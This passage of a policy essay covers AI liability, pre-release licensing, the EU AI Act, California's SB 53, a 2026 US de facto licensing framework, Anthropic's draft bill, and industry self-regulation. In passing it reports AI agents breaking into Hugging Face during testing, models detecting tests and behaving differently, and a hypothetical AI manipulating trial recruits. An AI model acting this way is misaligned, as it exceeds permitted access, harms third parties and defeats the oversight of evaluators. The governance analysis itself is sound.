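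The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the damage, a rule close to Ramakrishnan's doctrine. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may only need to show that a defect is likely. Companies can try to rebut all these presumptions.

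Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a European teenager's family might have a simpler claim than the Raines. The hacked company would have no claim, because only individuals can claim and the agent was not yet on the market. Developers generally do not have to pay if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. This defence may suit AI well, although member states may restrict it. Weil worries most about harm that science cannot predict.

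### Damages beyond any company's means

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason, because taking more care improves its chances of persuading a jury that it owes nothing. That incentive may be weak in practice, since few jurors would be lenient after a trillion-dollar disaster.

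A company that expects to be ruined may take greater risks. If it has caused an enormous loss and is waiting for the verdict, rushing out a more powerful model might earn enough to save it, and the company has little left to lose if that model also causes a disaster.

Weil's solution is to charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. A court would add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that similar behaviour might have caused. If there were one $10 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 such near misses, the developer would owe $10 billion for each near miss, which a large company might be able to pay. If there were only ten near misses for each catastrophe, the charge would be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt the developer in Ramakrishnan's example. Weil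 acknowledges that his proposal works only if near misses are common enough.

American law is far from allowing such awards. Courts reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and nine times the hacked company's loss is only $18 million.

Insurance could guarantee that some money is available. Weil wants developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Henson prefers an insurance pool with a cap on liability, like the one for nuclear plants. Six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to raise $15 billion, roughly the size of the American nuclear pool. A pool of that size would cover only 1.5 per cent of a $1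 trillion disaster.

Weil rejects a cap on liability because he sees liability mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes, and he thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. But he accepts that nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that destroyed the courts. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may have to approve AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs.

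## Licensing and testing frontier AI before release

Drug-style approval, which Weil would accept if near misses turn out to be rare, is one way to control a technology before it does damage. The table lists five ways and the kind of danger each suits.

| Control | Danger it suits | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Severe harm that nobody can separate from the benefit | Models already on sale do not clearly fit |
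| Approval before sale | Harm already in the product, which tests can find | A general-purpose model has no single use to test |
| Export control | Misuse abroad, when few countries can supply the product | Chinese developers publish strong models |
| Vetted access | Misuse, when officials can tell who is trustworthy | Anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| Rules on uses | Mistakes by organisations that obey the law | Criminals ignore the rules, and some accidents happen during testing |

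Deciding whether AI's harm is intrinsic narrows this choice but doesn't settle it. Regulators can strictly control dual-use technologies, as they do in laboratories that hold anthrax, and they approve chemotherapy even though its harm is intrinsic. An approval rule can also become a ban in practice, as the Supreme Court thought would happen if the drug law applied to cigarettes. A law that made developers prove they could control a superintelligent system would keep every such system off the market until someone found a way to control it. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for something close to this.

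### Models, uses or companies

Rules on AI models usually cover those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. For example, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use o1 in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* to argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below California's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The threshold is also hard to define. Officials would have to decide whether to count training runs that fail and restart, or the compute used to generate training data. States might decide differently,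 and companies could design their training to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that build the most powerful systems, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because risky financial products change quickly. A rule on companies would cover unreleased models, as well as work that concerns no particular model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for sabotage by employees.

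But o1-mini is a problem for this proposal too. If a small model can be dangerous, a small company might build one without reaching the spending threshold. Distillation makes that more likely, because copying a stronger model's answers costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses should keep a secondary role.

The best argument for regulating uses is that nobody can judge whether a model is safe enough without knowing what it is for. A model that makes a serious mistake once in 200 answers may be fine for planning holidays and unacceptable for setting insulin doses. Hospital and aviation regulators already know which mistakes matter in their fields, so they can set a pass mark for each task and leave harmless uses alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's electricity comparison supports this approach, as does a concern about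 political power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any administration could abuse a checkpoint that every model must pass. It prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed a Commerce Department centre to do since 2024.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models, because rules on uses make every customer responsible for compliance. In a hypothetical example, a rule on developers that costs ten companies $20 million each totals $200 million, while a rule on uses that costs 100,000 businesses $10,000 each totals $1 billion. A more serious problem with rules on uses is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had used them. Only rules on the developer could have applied to that break-in, but a government can have both kinds.

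### The licensing proposal of 2023

Licensing had prominent supporters early on. Sam Altman recommended it to the US Senate in May 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly to other developers. They proposed safety standards and a duty to report to the government. They suggested that governments might enforce the standards by requiring a licence to develop or release the most capable models.

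Governments mostly adopted reporting requirements but not licensing. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give officials certain test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, which did not become law, would have required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care, but not to get an official's approval.

### What drug approval would require

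In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for a regulator like the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define **approval regulation** as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. This definition excludes mandatory testing alone and licensing that does not depend on test results.

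A regulator's power to refuse approval makes companies test more, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would on their own. A drug company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because it earns most from its newest products and the agency will judge the next one. AI developers replace their models every few months, so this incentive should affect them at least as strongly.

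Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions that make drug approval workable. Officials can identify the product and the company, see that testing is happening, and measure the risk in established ways. It probably helps that only a few companies compete in each market. Frontier AI meets the conditions about companies fairly well, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but it meets the others less well.

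Unlike an approved drug, a general-purpose model has no single stated use, and it keeps changing after release as the developer retrains it, connects it to new tools or gives it more computing time per answer. Approving every use separately would be slow. Suppose a regulator wanted 3,000 trial runs, about as many as there are patients in a large drug trial, for each of 200 uses. If an expert needed ten minutes to judge each run, the work would take 100,000 hours, about a year's work for fifty people, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

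A regulator could instead test every model for a few severe dangers, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Drug regulators do something similar when they check for liver damage whatever disease the drug treats. But the FDA also weighs a drug's dangers against its benefit for a stated use, and an AI regulator would have no clear benefit to weigh for a model without one.

It is also unclear what would count as a trial. Laboratory tests of a model resemble the animal studies that come before human trials. A limited release is closer to a clinical trial, and Anthropic used one when it first gave Mythos to a handful of organisations. But carefully chosen organisations are the least likely to misuse a model, so such a release shows little about how criminals would use it. Researchers running a drug trial also know most of the side effects to look for and can estimate how often each occurs,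 but Carpenter and Ezell think AI involves harms whose probability nobody can estimate. Unlike a drug, a model can also detect that it is being tested, as some of Anthropic's did, and may behave differently as a result.

The timing of drug approval is the hardest part to copy. Massengill's elixir poisoned nobody while it was in the company's laboratory, but an AI agent can attack strangers during a test, and a thief can copy a model before its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A regulator could require permission before training begins, much as the FDA can stop a drug company from starting human trials. But there would be no model to test at that point, so the decision would have to depend on how well the company could contain and guard the model, which is how officials judge a pathogen laboratory.

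Pre-release approval would work best as a check for a few named dangers, combined with earlier inspection of the company. It would be much less thorough than drug approval, and the public might wrongly assume an approved model is safe for everything.

### The European Union's three categories

The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, regulates both uses and models. Three of its categories matter most here.

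| Category | Examples | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Unfair scoring of people by their social behaviour; manipulation that causes significant harm | Nobody may sell or use such systems | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Screening job applicants; grading exams | Risk management, human oversight and an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys |
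| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but European lawmakers postponed them that year because the technical standards were not ready.

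The first category comes close to banning intrinsic harm. Social scoring harms people when the software works as its owner wants, so better engineering would not help. The ban on manipulation might also cover companion apps that make users feel guilty about leaving, but only if this causes significant harm. The high-risk category is mostly about incidental harm, such as a recruitment program that rejects good candidates. The third category covers models because of their capabilities, whether or not anyone has used them to do damage. It resembles a hazard classification, with computing power as a rough proxy for the hazard.

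The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and assess the dangers, but unlike a drug maker, it can release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission can later restrict or recall the model. Even for high-risk uses, companies mostly carry out the assessment themselves.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. But the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and will trust them more. This gives companies a reason to sign and gives the code more influence than its legal status suggests.

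### California's disclosure law

After the veto of SB 1047, California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's recommendations for regulating large companies, but it keeps the compute threshold they criticise.

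A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

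SB 53 does not require companies to get government approval for a model. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, so the law relies on journalists, customers and courts to react to what companies disclose.

### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to frontier models. Developers can share a model up to thirty days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new law.

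Days later the Commerce Department stopped two models anyway, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the controls affected Anthropic's customers at home. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst kind of licensing. The government had set no threshold in advance and acted after customers had begun to rely on the models. Its relationship with Anthropic was already poor, so outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing the company.

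One possible defense, that officials had just learned of a way around the safeguards and had no better law to use, explains their choice of export controls better than their decision to act. With a published standard, officials would have known whether it mattered that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by federal officials, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A company has little freedom to decline a voluntary review after watching a competitor lose its best product overnight. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

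The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing those models with other governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework.

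Secrecy could also cause a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. When the government requires permission before someone speaks, American courts generally expect clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. An unpublished framework does not provide clear standards. The appeals court in Daniel Bernstein's case found a similar fault in the encryption export rules.

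The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It relies on cooperation from developers, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to cooperate. The government therefore mostly ignores open models, even though, unlike closed models, they cannot be withdrawn after release. Export controls cannot recall published weights either, though Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work if applied at the right points.

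### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a formal system on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully people build and govern it. This is an argument that the harm is incidental, yet the controls he wants are stricter than anything now in American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

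1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
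4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next.
5. Legislation would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The first two principles address dangers that arise before a model is released, which a drug-style check at the point of sale would miss. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. He would combine the rules with tighter chip export controls to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down.

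VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the suggested waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

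David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Bills often exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less, but start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them, according to an article in Lawfare.

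The waiting period also raises the suspicion that it would protect the leading company. A company that is 90 days ahead would lose its lead by waiting 90 days voluntarily, but would keep it if the law made every company wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. A waiting period can still be worthwhile when it helps the company that proposed it, provided that a regulator would use the delay to examine the model and could extend it after finding a problem.

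### The draft bill of October 2026

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Much of it was weaker than what Amodei later proposed. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and on Stanton and Lotz.

| | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or organisations they license |
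| Grounds for blocking | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| What officials can block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The draft took its damage thresholds from laws such as SB 53. In SB 53 they determine which risks a company has to plan for and report, but in the draft they limited when the government could intervene. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the threshold, since it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Officials would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen. That may be impossible with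 a biological weapon, which could take months to make after a model gives advice.

Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but the FDA can reanalyse the data. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

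Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft could even make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. That is plausible, because officials would have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 without doing so. But the department's freedom to act also made its decision look arbitrary. A better law could let officials pause a model quickly on published grounds and require them to justify a longer ban to a judge.

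Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill shows legislators what it is asking for, so a weak draft encourages them to pass a weak law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic did concede that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

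Sacks had the opposite complaint, that the draft would cover too many companies. It treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI, and he predicted that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of fixed thresholds supports him. If computing costs fell by 30 per cent a year, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $1.7 million in five years. Congress could let an agency raise the threshold, or add a test based on spending or revenue.

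Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

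## When self-regulation is trusted, and whether AI companies qualify

Unless Congress can override a veto, American AI companies will keep writing most of their own safety rules. People who debate whether to trust them often expect self-regulation to fail where the harm is intrinsic to the product, because a cigarette maker loses sales if it protects its customers' health. They think it can work where the harm is incidental, because a reactor operator can lose its business in a single accident. The records of tobacco, chemicals and nuclear power support the claim about intrinsic harm better than the claim about incidental harm.

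### The cigarette makers' promise

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the new evidence on smoking. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. The next month they ran a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. The companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not injurious, promised to cooperate with public health officials and announced a research committee led by a scientist.

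The committee and its successor spent nearly $300 million over four decades, and some of it paid for good science. Much of the money went to general questions about how disease develops, which were unlikely to embarrass the companies, and industry lawyers chose some of the projects. Even an honest committee would have had a problem, because if it had concluded in 1955 that smoking causes cancer, the companies' own promise would have required them to tell customers to stop buying cigarettes.

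Governments eventually wrote their distrust of the tobacco industry into a treaty, the WHO's tobacco convention. It took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 parties, though the United States never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008, the member countries adopted guidelines that describe an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy. The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings public, and to refuse voluntary codes offered in place of laws. Article 5.3 limits the companies' influence but doesn't remove it, because they can still sue governments and comment on proposed rules.

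The industry's history of deception helped produce Article 5.3, but the guidelines also cover state-owned tobacco companies, whatever their record. This suggests the drafters distrusted the business itself, since even an honest cigarette company would earn more when more people smoked.

### Chemical makers without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared the public would blame all of them. In 1988 their trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

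Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the pollution reports that American plants must file with the federal government. Their data covered about 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved against that benchmark.

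Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Once the programme had begun, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The association did not require outside inspections at the time and had not expelled any member for breaking the codes, so a dirty firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

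Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but that the programme appeared to reduce accidents by about two-thirds. Members chose to join, so neither estimate is as reliable as one from a randomised trial. Still, the same firms, under the same codes, seem to have done better at preventing the harm that also hurt them, which is what we would expect from their incentives. Neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution, which a plant releases even when it works as designed. An explosion can also kill the company's own workers and destroy its equipment.

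The association began requiring outside auditors to certify its members in the mid-2000s.

### Why nuclear operators policed one another

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators temporarily shut reactors of the same design elsewhere, and power companies cancelled many planned plants. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of that year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because every operator's future depended on the worst operator.

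Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident at any reactor would cost each of 50 operators $2 billion. If mutual inspections cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, they would save each operator an average of $20 million a year. Each operator would therefore benefit from paying $3 million a year for the inspections, and would have a financial interest in whether the others were careful.

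The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including staff borrowed from other companies' plants, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work and grades the plant. INPO's president has traditionally presented the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad grade is humiliating. The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance against damage to its own property. The operators jointly own the main insurer and share its losses, and it requires them to belong to INPO.

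The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure under this system can remove a company's top managers, but also that the system depends on the government. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but it had not changed enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning account of its managers, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

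In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the mid-1990s it had about one. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages staff to admit mistakes but leaves the public unable to judge the inspectors. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

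Most nuclear operators were also regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons, and state officials usually let them recover reasonable costs through electricity prices. Oil companies had neither advantage when they tried something similar. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the American government halted deepwater drilling by every company for several months, so the whole industry shared the loss. A presidential commission recommended a body like INPO and warned that the industry's lobbying group should not run it, but the companies set up a safety centre inside that group.

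### What the three industries had, and what AI has

These histories suggest four conditions for trusting an industry to regulate itself. The table compares them.

| Condition | Tobacco after 1954 | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts its rivals | No, ordinary use does the harm | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Outsiders verify safety | No | Not required by the programme | INPO and federal inspectors | Sometimes, often by invitation |
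| Careless firms face real sanctions | No | Expulsion was possible but unused | Yes | Not from other AI companies |
| A regulator can step in | Barely | Yes, on pollution and safety | Yes, it can shut a plant | Partly |

The source of the harm matters most for the first condition, but incidental harm does not guarantee the other three.

**Shared loss** is uncertain for AI because the leading companies compete for the same customers. Suppose an accident at one company costs a rival $2 billion through new regulation but brings it $3 billion in business from worried customers. The rival comes out $1 billion ahead and has no financial reason to police anyone. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI had to limit the release of its own. But rivals still released new models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A catastrophe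 would hurt every developer, but self-regulation depends on smaller accidents that warn the industry while there is still time to react, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power without killing anyone.

AI companies are subject to some **outside verification**. METR reviewed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has paid outside organisations to attack its safeguards. But in most cases the company decides whom to invite and what they may see. INPO, by contrast, sends teams to nuclear plants on a regular schedule, whether or not the plants' managers want them. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside each AI company would move the industry closer to that arrangement.

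AI companies face almost no **sanctions** from one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and information about threats, and other companies have since joined. The Forum does not publish grades for its members or fine them.

Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. But insurance can also make firms more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, prices and conditions outweigh that effect. Trout expects them to do so most readily for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because the market does little to discourage those.

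For frontier AI, Trout recommends one specialised insurer for a few major developers, similar to the nuclear operators' insurer and preferably a mutual, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover, and would not let a developer comply by setting up an insurer only for itself. The hardest part would be setting a price, since insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

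**A regulator to back up self-regulation** is developing in Europe, where the European Commission can fine developers and restrict their models. In the United States, California requires safety plans but does not evaluate them, and the Commerce Department's power to remove a model does little to guide companies while its standards are secret. Nuclear operators in INPO knew much more about what would lead the NRC to intervene.

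### Commitments kept, missed and withdrawn

AI companies have made public promises that others can check. In July 2023, seven of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to have their models tested before release and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by summer 2024.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

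These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its weights well and say little about it, since a detailed description would help thieves. But precautions and commitments that outsiders cannot check give them little reason to trust a company.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a document on the model's safety. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

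Anthropic made one of the strongest promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The policy still exists, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company cited it in September as a guide to when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards.

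The case for the change was that a company that paused alone would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce overall risk. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the result as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. In 2025, OpenAI had already said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

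Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct. If three companies are a few months apart and one stops for a year, the other two will probably reach the same capabilities anyway. But this is a strong argument against relying on self-regulation, because the promise was most valuable in a close race to build powerful models, which was when keeping it became too great a competitive disadvantage.

Other critics considered the original policy weak from the start. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm existing chatbots can do, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Criminals had already misused Claude for fraud and malicious software.

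### "Not a safe AI company"

The dispute over Anthropic's promises became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a coalition accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories said the company had used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

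More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. This range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's view, but it also means they do not agree on what a safe company would do. Some of them also run or have invested in other technology companies.

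The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, based it on three charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it. The second, that it removed its pause commitments, is a matter of record. The third, that it lobbied to weaken safety bills, is more disputed. Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but the company also supported California's SB 53 when much of the industry preferred no state rules.

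Anthropic defended its record in more general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially. Amodei had made the same argument in October. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he cited as evidence the decision to hold back Mythos for four months and Anthropic's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. Both decisions probably cost the company money. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which suggests that one company's example can spread and that rivals may copy Anthropic's retreat as well.

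Nate Soares, who signed the statement, discusses the idea of racing more safely than others in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it can ever be right to build something that threatens everyone because a competitor would build it more dangerously, but he thinks anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to end the race. Mowshowitz (2026) is milder in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calling Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

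The coalition chose Anthropic because of how the company presents itself, and did not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. That comparison hardly matters for self-regulation, because if competition can make the company best known for safety give up its promise to pause, other companies' promises deserve no more confidence.

Going public adds pressure from shareholders. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on the day of the offering, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared recent advances in AI to a car whose top speed has risen from 60 miles an hour to 200. He said Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90 and use the rest of its new ability to work carefully,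 though 90 is still 50% faster than the old speed.

### Denying danger and advertising it

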